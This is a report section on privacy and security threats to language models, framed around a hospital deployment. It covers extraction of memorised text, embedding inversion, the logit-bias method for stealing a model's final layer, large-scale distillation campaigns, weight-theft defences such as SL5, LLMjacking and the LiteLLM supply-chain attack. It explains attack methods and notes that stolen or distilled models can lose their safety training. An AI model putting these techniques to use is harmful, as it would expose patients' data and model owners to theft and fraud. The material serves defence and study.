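Researchers disagree about how much fine-tuning increases extraction. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose, then tested them on 81 other books. Their paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, reports recovering up to 85–90% of a book, with single passages of more than 460 words. Cooper, who also worked on the study of commercial models, accepts the long passages as real extraction but rejects the percentages. The score counts any match of five words,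 pools 100 outputs for each excerpt, and uses summaries that already supply names and events.

A later version of the paper reports controls showing that chance matches would produce results well below its own. Its breakdown of matches by length supports part of Cooper's objection. In tests on authors whose work was not used for fine-tuning, 76.6% of the counted words were in matches of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in matches of 50 or more. But some books had far more long matches. In GPT-4o's output, for example, matches of at least 50 words covered 68.9% of *Coraline*. The evidence supports the claim that some books can be extensively recovered, but not that the higher percentages apply to books in general.

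How readily a model reproduces famous books is a poor guide to how readily it would reproduce patient letters, because the web contains many copies and quotations of the books. Direct medical evidence is scarce. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) cites an earlier study in which basic probes failed to extract patients' identifiers from a language model trained on medical data. The earlier study warned that more advanced attacks might succeed.

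### Inverting models and stored embeddings

To invert a classifier, the attacker starts with a blank or random image and adjusts its pixels to raise the score for a chosen class. The attacker uses the same gradients as for an adversarial example, but aims to produce a recognisable image. Inversion threatens privacy most when a class contains only one person. If the hospital used face recognition at its staff entrance, inverting the class for one nurse could produce a likeness of that nurse.

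A related attack, attribute inference, infers an unknown detail about a person. Someone who knows a patient's age, postcode and medication could try several diagnoses and see which one the model scores as most likely. A correct guess doesn't prove that the patient's record was in the training data, because the model may just have learned which diagnosis usually goes with that medication.

Embedding inversion recovers text from its embedding, a list of numbers that an application stores to represent the text. Many assistants convert each document into an embedding so that documents with similar meanings have similar numbers. The hospital could use embeddings to find earlier letters relevant to a new email. Staff may assume an embedding is anonymous because its numbers look meaningless.

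An attacker who steals an embedding e and can use the same embedding program E can search for a text x that gives nearly the same numbers:

minimise over x the distance ‖E(x) − e‖

One method trains a model to guess a text from its embedding, embeds the guess, and uses the difference between the two embeddings to correct it, repeating this several times. Researchers have recovered short passages this way, often word for word. Long documents are harder to recover because a single embedding summarises more text. The hospital should protect its embeddings as carefully as the letters, including any embeddings that an outside company stores.

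### A limit on what one record can reveal

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the result of training. Let D and D′ be datasets that differ in one record, M the randomised training program, and S any set of possible trained models. The program is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all such D, D′ and S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for exceeding the e^ε limit. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, seeing the model can raise an attacker's odds that a record was in the training data by a factor of at most e, about 2.72. An attacker who starts at even odds can therefore become at most 73% sure (2.72/3.72), and one who starts at 1 in 100 can become at most about 2.7% sure.

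The same inequality limits membership attacks. When ε = 1 and δ = 0, an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can't have a true-positive rate above 0.27%, so the 10% in the earlier example would be impossible. This limit holds even if the attacker has the weights and unlimited computing power.

To train this way, the developer computes the gradient g_i separately for each example and shortens it if its length exceeds a limit C. This is called clipping:

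ḡ_i = g_i · min(1, C/‖g_i‖)

The program adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise and updates the weights:

w_new = w − (η/B) · (Σ ḡ_i + noise)

where B is the number of examples in the batch. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σC, so it is large enough to obscure the contribution of any one example. An accounting program calculates the total ε over all the steps. Larger batches spread the noise over more examples, which makes the updates more accurate.

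The guarantee depends on what counts as one record. If the hospital protects each letter separately, a patient with 20 letters gets much weaker protection than a patient with one, so the hospital should treat all of a patient's letters as a single record. Differential privacy also doesn't protect records that the assistant looks up while running, and a hostile email could still expose them.

### The cost in accuracy

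*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter Google language model pretrained with differential privacy. The privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The team tested the model on about a million training samples and detected no memorised text, but did detect some in every earlier Gemma model it compared.

VaultGemma scored 51.8 on a set of easy science questions, compared with 71.3 for the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. On a trivia test, it scored 11.2 and Gemma 3 scored 39.8. Privacy may not explain the whole gap, since VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 training data and recipe. The team puts its performance at about the level of ordinary models from five years earlier.

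Fine-tuning with differential privacy can also make a model much less accurate. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with and without differential privacy. At ε = 3, accuracy at sorting news articles by topic fell from 90.1% to 75.3%. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it fell from 79.5% to 46.2%, where guessing among the three answers would give about 33%. Relaxing the guarantee to ε = 8 raised the second score only to 48.3%.

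These are small models, and larger ones may lose less. But for the hospital, a loss on this scale would make the drafts much worse, and at ε = 3 the guarantee still allows an attacker to go from even odds that a record was in the training data to about 95%. Jebreel and Sánchez favour ordinary measures against overfitting, such as stopping training early, which weakened membership attacks without making the model less accurate. These measures give no mathematical guarantee, so a stronger attack may still succeed.

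### Deleting a letter after training

Suppose a patient asks the hospital to delete a letter that it has already used for fine-tuning. Deleting the file from cloud storage does nothing to the weights. If g_t is the gradient at step t, the weights after T steps are

w_T = w_0 − η · (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_T)

Even if the hospital had saved the letter's gradient, subtracting it wouldn't undo the letter's influence, because the program calculated every later gradient with weights that the letter had already changed.

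The hospital can remove the influence completely by fine-tuning the original downloaded model again without the letter. This is feasible for a modest collection of letters, and the hospital could handle several requests at once. Repeating pretraining for every request would be far too expensive for the developer of a large model. Embeddings are simpler because the hospital can delete the letter's embedding.

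Unlearning methods try to avoid retraining by adjusting the finished weights, for example by raising the loss on the letter while keeping it low on others. It is hard to tell whether they worked. Developers often check with membership inference, but a weak test can fail to detect a letter that still influences the model.

A model that no longer reproduces a text may still have it memorised. Liu and colleagues found that the base version of Llama 3.1 405B readily reproduced text from books, while the version trained to follow instructions hardly did. Fine-tuning the instruction-trained version on one novelist's books brought most of the text back. They used the score that Cooper disputes, so the amount recovered is uncertain, but the result suggests that a model's ordinary answers are not a reliable test of deletion.

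If the hospital retrains the model, it also has to delete the old model and its backups, because the letter influenced every saved copy of the old weights.

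## Copying a model and stealing its weights

People use "model theft" to mean three different things. In parameter extraction, the attacker sends a model queries and calculates its weights from the answers. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. In weight theft, someone copies the file that contains the weights.

| Method | What the taker has afterwards | What happens to the owner's safeguards |
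|---|---|---|
| Parameter extraction | Some or all of the weights, exactly or nearly so | A complete copy would still refuse what the original was trained to refuse; separate filters stay with the owner |
| Distillation | A different model that imitates the original on the kinds of questions asked | The new model refuses only what its own training teaches it to refuse |
| Weight theft | The same model, complete | The copy still refuses at first, but the thief can train that away; filters, logs and account bans stay with the owner |

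Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, warned that thieves can remove a stolen model's safety training.

For the hospital, weight theft is mainly a privacy problem, because only its fine-tuning on patient letters is secret. A company that sells access to a secret model has more to lose. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

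### Solving for a small model's weights

Suppose the hospital's website has a calculator that estimates the probability p that a patient will miss an appointment. It uses logistic regression, a linear model with d inputs x, d weights w and a constant b, called the bias:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Rearranging this gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

If the calculator returns exact probabilities, each query gives the attacker one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns. The attacker therefore needs d + 1 queries, chosen so that no equation follows from the others. Setting every input to zero gives b. Setting one input to 1 and the rest to zero gives that input's weight plus b.

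With two inputs, three queries are enough. If the calculator returns 0.119 for (0, 0), the left side of the equation is −2, so b = −2. If it returns 0.269 for (1, 0), the left side is −1 and the first weight is 1. If it returns 0.5 for (0, 1), the left side is 0 and the second weight is 2.

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues used such equations to copy models they had trained on Amazon's cloud service. One copy took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and another took 1,485 queries and 149 seconds. Both agreed with the originals on every input tested. Google then required model owners who charged other users to charge at least 50 cents per 1,000 queries. At that minimum, 1,485 queries would cost about 74 cents.

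Hiding a model's output probabilities makes extraction slower but doesn't prevent it. When the models they attacked returned only a label, Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries, but their copies still matched the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs.

Large language models are much harder to copy this way. According to *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, equation solving takes one to four queries per parameter and requires the attacker to know the model's architecture. Even at one query per parameter, copying the hospital's language model would take 70 billion queries. The known methods for copying whole networks also fail on large language models, partly because they rely on tiny input changes, which text doesn't allow.

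### What stacked scores reveal

An attacker may still be able to recover part of a language model. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the final layer of commercial models. Just before a model chooses a token, it has a list of h internal numbers, where h is its hidden size. The final layer is a matrix W that turns this list, g, into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

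scores = W · g(prompt)

The vocabulary is much larger than h. Every list of scores is a combination of the same h columns of W, however many prompts the attacker sends.

Take a toy model with four tokens and a hidden size of two. Three prompts might give these scores:

| Token | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

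Each score for prompt C is the score for B minus the score for A, so C adds no new information. The scores for any further prompt would also be a combination of those for A and B. The rank of a matrix is the number of its independent columns. Here it is two, so the attacker has found the hidden size without seeing any weights.

Real scores contain rounding errors, which make every column look slightly independent. The attacker therefore calculates the matrix's singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes, and looks for a sharp drop. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden size of 2,048, the drop came after 2,047 values. The same calculation also gives the final layer multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix.

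Commercial services didn't return full lists of scores. OpenAI's service returned log probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let users raise the score of any token. The attackers raised four tokens at a time into the top five, compared each one's log probability with that of a fixed reference token, and subtracted the amount they had added. They repeated this across the vocabulary to get the full list.

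Finding the hidden size cost $1 for OpenAI's ada model, $2 for babbage and between $200 and $800 for two versions of GPT-3.5. Extracting the final layer cost $4 for ada and $12 for babbage. The team estimated that doing the same for the GPT-3.5 versions would cost $2,000 to $8,000, but didn't carry out that attack. OpenAI confirmed that the hidden sizes were correct and asked the team not to publish the GPT-3.5 sizes.

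OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues suggest, among other defences, preventing users from adjusting scores and seeing log probabilities in the same query. Hiding the log probabilities wouldn't be enough, because the team also found slower methods that don't need them.

The final layer is a small part of a large model. In the open model LLaMA 65B, it has about 262 million (32,000 × 8,192) of the 65 billion weights, or 0.4%. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the other layers and no immediate practical use for the one they recovered.

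### The distillation campaigns alleged in 2026

To distil a model, a developer collects the model's answers to many prompts and trains another model to predict those answers token by token. The original model can also grade the new model's attempts, and the grades serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. Laboratories routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but most leading providers of closed models forbid others to distil theirs.

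In a letter dated 12 February 2026 to a US congressional committee, OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that OpenAI also described Chinese companies using unauthorised resellers and third-party routers to get round its access restrictions.

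Eleven days later, Anthropic alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and in some cases from what other firms had seen on their own platforms. It says it traced the metadata to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of the MiniMax traffic fitted that company's public product plans, and nearly half of the traffic moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The evidence is fairly specific, but the post doesn't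 include the underlying records, so outsiders can't check it.

In *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, a CNN report published the same day, Liu (2026) says CNN asked all three companies for comment but includes no reply from any of them. DeepSeek had not publicly answered OpenAI's allegations by then either.

On 8 September, the National Security Agency and other US agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of model distillation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Anthropic then accused seven China-based laboratories, including Alibaba, Zhipu and Xiaomi, of distilling Claude. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives a figure of 151 million exchanges for an operation attributed to Alibaba, more than nine times February's total for three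 companies. The figure is second-hand, since the ClawBeat piece is a short summary of an article in The Hacker News.

These numbers don't show how much the accused companies' models gained. If the average answer had 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would yield 16 billion tokens. That is about 0.15% of an 11-trillion-token pretraining set, but it would be a very large fine-tuning set. EconoTimes notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's wider AI industry. A proper test would compare models trained with and without Claude's answers, which only the accused companies could easily do.

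Anthropic nevertheless claims that the companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models. It supports US export controls on advanced chips and argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for them, because distilling at this scale requires such chips. But the provider's machines compute the original model's answers. The distiller needs its own chips for training, and Anthropic doesn't say how many. Anthropic also warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards. This is plausible, since a distiller can leave refusals out of the training data, but the post reports no test of the resulting models.

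### Whether distillation is theft

Fortune (2026) describes the dispute as being about where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. It also says Anthropic accused the companies of violating "corporate law", but the Anthropic passage it quotes mentions only terms of service and regional restrictions. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

The case against calling distillation theft is that the owner still has its model. The distiller receives answers that the service was built to provide, and may have paid for them. Computer Weekly adds that critics widely accuse the same US companies of training on other people's work without permission. Those companies therefore can't easily argue that learning from someone else's output without consent is always theft, though this doesn't excuse the distillers.

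How the distillers got access is a separate matter from whether they could train on the answers. Using a stolen credit card, as ClawBeat says some of them did, is wrong whatever they do with the answers. Opening accounts under false names to avoid a ban is deceptive even if they pay in full. Whether a developer may train on answers it obtained honestly depends on the contract and on intellectual property law, so "unauthorised distillation" is a more accurate term than "theft" for the training itself.

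### Limits, account checks and watermarks

A rate limit caps how many queries an account can send in a given time. It works against one account sending millions of queries, but distillers can spread the queries across many accounts. The 16 million exchanges Anthropic alleged in February average about 670 per account, which an ordinary programmer could easily reach.

The provider can make accounts harder to open by verifying identities and payment details, and can look for accounts that share a card or send similar prompts at coordinated times. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational, security research and start-up accounts, which it says fraudsters exploited most. However, it found one reseller running more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixing distillation with ordinary customers' requests. Banning every account that sends suspicious prompts would also cut off some of those customers.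 A distiller can also avoid account checks by buying saved conversations from someone else.

A watermark is meant to reveal copying afterwards. The provider's software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half before each token and slightly favours one half. Text written without the key should contain about 50% favoured tokens. If k of n tokens are favoured, the provider can calculate

z = (k − n/2) / √(n/4)

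If 560 of 1,000 tokens are favoured, z is about 3.8. A z that high would occur by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 texts. A model trained on enough watermarked text can pick up some of the same preference, so the provider can test a competitor's model for it.

Rewording the watermarked answers or mixing them with other data weakens the signal. Even a clear signal doesn't prove the use of fraudulent accounts, because the competitor may have scraped watermarked text that customers had published. Anthropic doesn't mention watermarks among its countermeasures. It says it is developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for distillation without making them worse for customers, but gives no details.

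### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

None of these measures stops someone who can copy the weight file. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 attack vectors (ways to get closer to a model's weights). It found evidence that attackers had already used the vast majority of them against real systems.

| Category | Vectors | Example |
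|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using a software flaw that its maker doesn't know about |
| Misusing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Exploiting a deliberate weakness in a security product |
| Avoiding the main defences | 3 | Taking a less protected copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Extraction or distillation through queries |
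| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Reading signals that equipment gives off |
| Physical access | 7 | Planting a malicious device in an office |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromising a supplier with access |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee or getting an agent hired |

Strong protection in one category doesn't make up for a gap in another. If a researcher leaves a copy of the weights on a laptop, a thief can steal it without getting past the guards at the data centre. Meta and Mistral both had models leak, and RAND counts at least one of these, arguably both, among the most capable of its time.

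The experts also rated how likely each kind of attacker was to succeed with each vector. They largely agreed about amateurs and criminals but much less about states, whose operations often stay secret. RAND therefore warns that its ratings may be too low. The ratings mostly assume a foreign state acting secretly, and a company would find it much harder to resist intelligence services operating in their own country.

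### Five attackers and five levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes, OC1 to OC5, by their "operational capacity", meaning their skills and resources. Each security level is the protection needed against the class with the same number.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of the added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access controls, multifactor login, regular updates |
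| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, managed encryption keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights, eight layers |

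The lists of measures are informed guesses, and RAND doesn't present them as a complete standard. The experts agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others doubted any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible.

Laboratories don't publish their security levels. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few might have begun some SL4 work and that others were far behind. Her estimate is informed, but it is personal and now dated. She also helps run the SL5 Task Force, which wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5.

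### The 2026 SL5 standard

In March 2026, the task force published a preliminary draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The standard is meant to counter an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The task force wants leading laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. The draft focuses on work that takes years to prepare, such as constructing buildings and designing chips.

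The design keeps all training and internal use of protected models on a network with no outside connections. Machines that need direct access to the weights sit in isolated areas of this network called "weight enclaves". Only tested and cryptographically signed programs may run there, so researchers can't type in new code and try it out. Experiments written by AI models run elsewhere on the network, in confined environments. The draft also requires chips that can hide a model's weights from the server that hosts them, which current products don't fully do.

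Each enclave has to be in a single building. The building rules draw on US government standards for rooms that hold secret intelligence. They require unbroken walls, shielding against radio signals, and double-door entrances that admit only authorised people. They ban wireless devices and allow windows only where safety codes require them.

Staff are divided into five sensitivity tiers, and each higher tier brings more vetting and monitoring. Only people in the highest tier may enter a protected area without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. Two people must approve any critical operation on the weights. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough on their own to keep out a capable state's agents.

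### How much time a narrow link buys

The draft also requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave an enclave. If a file has S bytes and the link carries r bits per second, copying it out takes at least

t = 8S / r

The hospital's model is 140 GB, or 1.12 trillion bits.

| Outbound limit | Time to copy 140 GB |
|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 112 seconds |
| 100 Mbit/s | About 3 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | About 13 days |
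| 35 kbit/s | About a year |

At about four bytes per token, a 1 Mbit/s link can carry roughly 30,000 tokens per second. That would be more than enough for the hospital's drafts, but far too little for a service with millions of users. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave.

Thiergart and colleagues say that such a limit can prevent theft even if nobody notices the attempt. This is true only if copying the weights would take longer than they stay valuable. At 1 Mbit/s, an undetected thief would have the hospital's model in 13 days. A thief who first reduced each weight from 16 bits to 4 would have a somewhat less accurate version in just over three days. The limit therefore has to be based on the smallest version worth stealing. Larger models are easier to protect, since a terabyte takes about 93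 days to copy at 1 Mbit/s.

The limit has to cover every route out, including backups. It can't stop someone from walking out with a drive, so the draft combines it with controls on buildings and staff. Some of the experts RAND consulted considered output limits extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

### Whether SL5 is worth its cost

The main argument for SL5 is that a state could steal a model capable of automating AI research and use it to build better models, and the theft couldn't be undone. In an essay for IFP, a US think tank, researchers from the RAND study propose a national sprint to reach SL5. They expect AI to make less well-funded attackers more dangerous. Thiergart adds that rivals who have caught up would still have a reason to sabotage a laboratory's models, so strong security would matter even if the weights were no longer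 worth stealing.

These measures could seriously hinder research. Training one model across several sites involves constantly exchanging large amounts of data, but under the draft, anything above the link's limit must be carried between enclaves on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make such training infeasible. Government-style vetting would be slow, and Thiergart notes that laboratories employ many foreign researchers whom they can't easily replace. She expects strictly limiting what each employee may know, as US secret programmes do, would slow research far too much.

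A protected model would also have to stay off the public internet. To sell the model's answers, the owner would need a less isolated copy, which distillers could then query. SL5 therefore suits a model most valuable for its owner's internal research, which Thiergart and colleagues treat as a primary use.

Whether SL5 is justified depends mainly on how far the secret model is ahead of those that anyone can download. If the lead is a few months, slower research could harm the model's owner more than a theft would. The case for SL5 is much stronger if the model can do most of a research team's work and no rival has anything similar. Nobody knows in advance which situation a laboratory will face, so it makes sense to begin the slow work on buildings and chips now and decide later whether to accept the daily restrictions. The hospital would benefit far more from the basic measures in SL1 and SL2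 than from SL5.

### Techniques that leak without any weights

Even perfect protection of the weights would leave a laboratory's methods exposed. A better way to train a model may take only a few lines of code. A 4-kilobyte program crosses a 1 Mbit/s link in about 0.03 seconds, and an employee can remember the idea.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a competitor who acquired two years of secret improvements could get the same result with an eighth of the computation. The competitor would still need data and chips to train a model, whereas someone who steals weights only has to run them.

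The team lists 44 ways such techniques can leak, including casual conversations, conference talks and visible computer screens. Its five levels of protection rely increasingly on compartmentalisation, which means dividing projects so that few people know a whole technique. The lower levels mostly require ordinary good practice. The top two may require restricting researchers' travel and communication. They can also interfere with daily work more than protecting weights does, because researchers need to discuss ideas but rarely need to copy a weight file.

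Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow a laboratory to protect its weights and its techniques at different security levels. It might choose level 4 for weights and level 2 for techniques if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights. The lower level spares researchers the strictest rules, but a competitor that already has enough data and chips may prefer to steal the less protected techniques.

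## Break-ins through accounts, packages and shared hardware

Only five of the 38 attack vectors on RAND's list are specific to AI. The rest would work against almost any computer system, and attackers also use them to steal patient letters or to run models at someone else's expense. The hospital relies on logins to keep strangers out of its cloud account, and it checks downloaded software to keep malicious code off its machines. It relies on the operator to keep other tenants away and to defend the underlying systems. Each of these protections has failed in at least one published case.

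### From a stolen key to a resale service

A program that uses a cloud service identifies itself with a key, a long string of characters that it sends with every request. No person is present to enter a code from a phone, so anyone who copies the key can use it. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) attributes 83% of compromises to identity compromise.

LLMjacking means using stolen credentials or exposed servers to run language models at someone else's expense. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* describes cases that Google and its incident-response business Mandiant investigated in 2026. One group collected keys from public code on GitHub and tested them with requests too small to set off the victims' alerts. More often, intruders got in with a stolen cloud credential. In several cases, the victim's AI services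 were off and the intruders turned them on. The hospital runs its own model and doesn't pay the operator for model responses, but a thief with its cloud key could still start a model service in its name.

The thief can then sell the access. Google found that some criminals break in and others run resale services, which Google calls LLM Mixers. A customer sends a prompt to the reseller, whose software forwards it with a stolen key, and the model provider bills the key's owner. One reseller, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of models that would cost $100 to $250 from a legitimate seller. Google infers from this price that Jet Night can profit only by using stolen keys. The service has announced several outages, probably because victims noticed the theft and revoked their keys.

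One of Jet Night's suppliers made more than 500,000 calls in less than eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million.

CrowdStrike (2026), a US security company, reports a faster case, with nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. Shivam describes the steps in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*. In May 2026 an attacker used a long-term key to enter a cloud account and checked what it allowed. The account had no access to the models, so the attacker obtained temporary credentials and wider permissions. SiliconANGLE adds that these included administrator rights, and that the attacker submitted the form on intended use that the operator requires before unlocking the models. The requests that followed varied in length and went to several models and regions, so CrowdStrike thinks many came from customers of a resale service. The operator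 eventually throttled the traffic. CrowdStrike does not say how large the bill was.

Attackers don't need a key if the owner has left a model server open to the internet. The security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, the decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most came from people looking for usable models, trying stolen keys or probing for configuration files. One group sent it their complete instructions for an AI agent designed to break into other systems. If the hospital left its own server open, it wouldn't be billed per token, but strangers could use up its computing capacity and query a model trained on patient letters.

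### Which limits and alerts would have worked

A rate limit takes effect immediately because the service counts requests as they arrive. Suppose the hospital did buy answers from a model service and needed 2,000 drafts in an eight-hour day, or about four a minute. A limit of ten a minute would leave room for busy periods. At $2 a call, the price in Google's case, different limits would have had these effects over eight hours:

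| Limit | Most calls | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|
| None, as in Google's case | More than 500,000 | Nearly $1 million |
| 60 calls a minute | 28,800 | $57,600 |
| 10 calls a minute | 4,800 | $9,600 |
| $500 a day | 250 | $500 |

A rate limit alone still allows a large bill if each call is expensive, so the hospital would also need a spending cap that stops the service automatically. At about $125,000 an hour, the hospital would lose more than $60,000 if an administrator took 30 minutes to read a warning email. The operator also has to calculate charges quickly, because a cap based on figures several hours old would let the spending continue for those hours.

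The Hacker News (2026) reports an unverified claim by a Google Cloud customer that a stolen key led to $82,314.44 in charges in two days, more than 450 times the customer's usual monthly bill of $180. If the claim is true, a cap at ten times the usual bill would have prevented about 98% of the charges.

In CrowdStrike's case, an alert about the burst of requests would have come too late, since few people can respond within two minutes. But the attacker first had to gain administrator rights and file the access form. Both are rare in a hospital that doesn't use the service, so an alert for either could justify waking someone at night. A limit of ten requests a minute would have held the two-minute burst to 20 requests.

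An attacker with administrator rights may be able to raise the limit or turn off the alert, so the hospital should set both from a separate management account with different credentials. Many cloud operators let customers use such an account to block whole services, whatever permissions someone later gains in the ordinary account. The hospital doesn't buy model answers, so it could block the services that sell them without losing anything it uses. Replacing long-term keys with credentials that expire after about an hour would also help, although intruders steal active sessions too.

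### Files that run code when they load

A model's weights are numbers, but some of the file formats that store them can also contain instructions. The PyTorch library has traditionally saved models in Python's pickle format, which records the steps for rebuilding an object in memory. One kind of step calls a function by name. It normally helps rebuild a table of weights, but an attacker can use it to run commands on the computer as the file loads. The model may still work perfectly afterwards, in which case testing its answers won't reveal the attack.

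Safer formats leave out the instructions. A file in the safetensors format, which Hugging Face developed, begins with a list of its tables, giving the name, number type, shape and position of each, and the rest is raw numbers. The loading program uses the list to find each table's bytes and copy them into memory. The format has no way to call a function, so an attacker would have to find a bug in the loading program. Recent versions of PyTorch can still open pickle files, but by default they accept only approved instructions.

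Safetensors protects only the file that holds the weights. A downloaded model may also come with Python code for an unusual design, and the loading software runs that code if the user permits it. A safe format also doesn't detect backdoors in the weights themselves.

Datasets can cause the same problem. Some need their own program to read them, and others include configuration files with templates, which are text containing expressions for the software to evaluate. If the software evaluates a stranger's template without strict limits, the stranger can run code. Chizhik (2026), in *Hugging Face Hacked*, argues that anyone who processes outside data with such features is operating a system that runs outsiders' code and should protect it accordingly.

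### How a security scanner led to LiteLLM

The hospital's model server depends on many software packages that other people maintain. LiteLLM is a popular package that lets one application send requests to many model providers. Its gateway is an attractive target because it often holds keys for all of those providers. Python developers usually download LiteLLM from PyPI, the public registry of Python packages.

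On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code looked for secrets including cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys that administrators use to log in to servers. It encrypted what it found and sent it to an address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own.

In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, trace the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that their automated build system used. The system fetched Trivy without specifying a fixed version, and so ran a compromised one. It also kept long-lived publishing passwords where every step of the build could read them. The attackers probably took the PyPI password this way and uploaded their versions directly. They never changed LiteLLM's public source code, so customers could not have detected the attack by reading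 it.

FutureSearch, which published *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), was the first to report the attack to the registry. Integrity360, a security firm, says FutureSearch noticed the attack because a mistake in the malware made it start copies of itself until the machine crashed. Without that mistake, the attack might have gone unnoticed for longer. The attackers later used automated accounts to flood the public discussion with spam and a maintainer's account to close it.

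LiteLLM says the malicious packages were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, and counts more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is much more credible, because PyPI runs the registry and its download count is consistent with the longer period. LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installations a week, or at most about 2,000 a minute. That would be at most about 80,000 installations of all versions in 40 minutes, well below the number of malicious downloads alone. The number of victims is still unknown, since an automated system may download the same package many times a day.

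Datadog Security Labs describes the LiteLLM compromise as one step in a campaign called TeamPCP, which had already compromised Trivy and several other projects. CrowdStrike saw intruders enter cloud accounts in the days after an initial compromise, using credentials probably stolen by a program it calls TeamPCPCloudStealer. A compromised package can therefore leave the hospital with the same bill as a stolen key, even if its staff never reveal a password.

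### Fixed versions and waiting periods

PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version. Developers can instead use a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package so that the installer rejects anything else. People who used LiteLLM's official container image escaped the attack because it specified fixed versions. But a lock file would not have protected a developer who updated it during those two and a half hours, because it would have recorded the malicious version.

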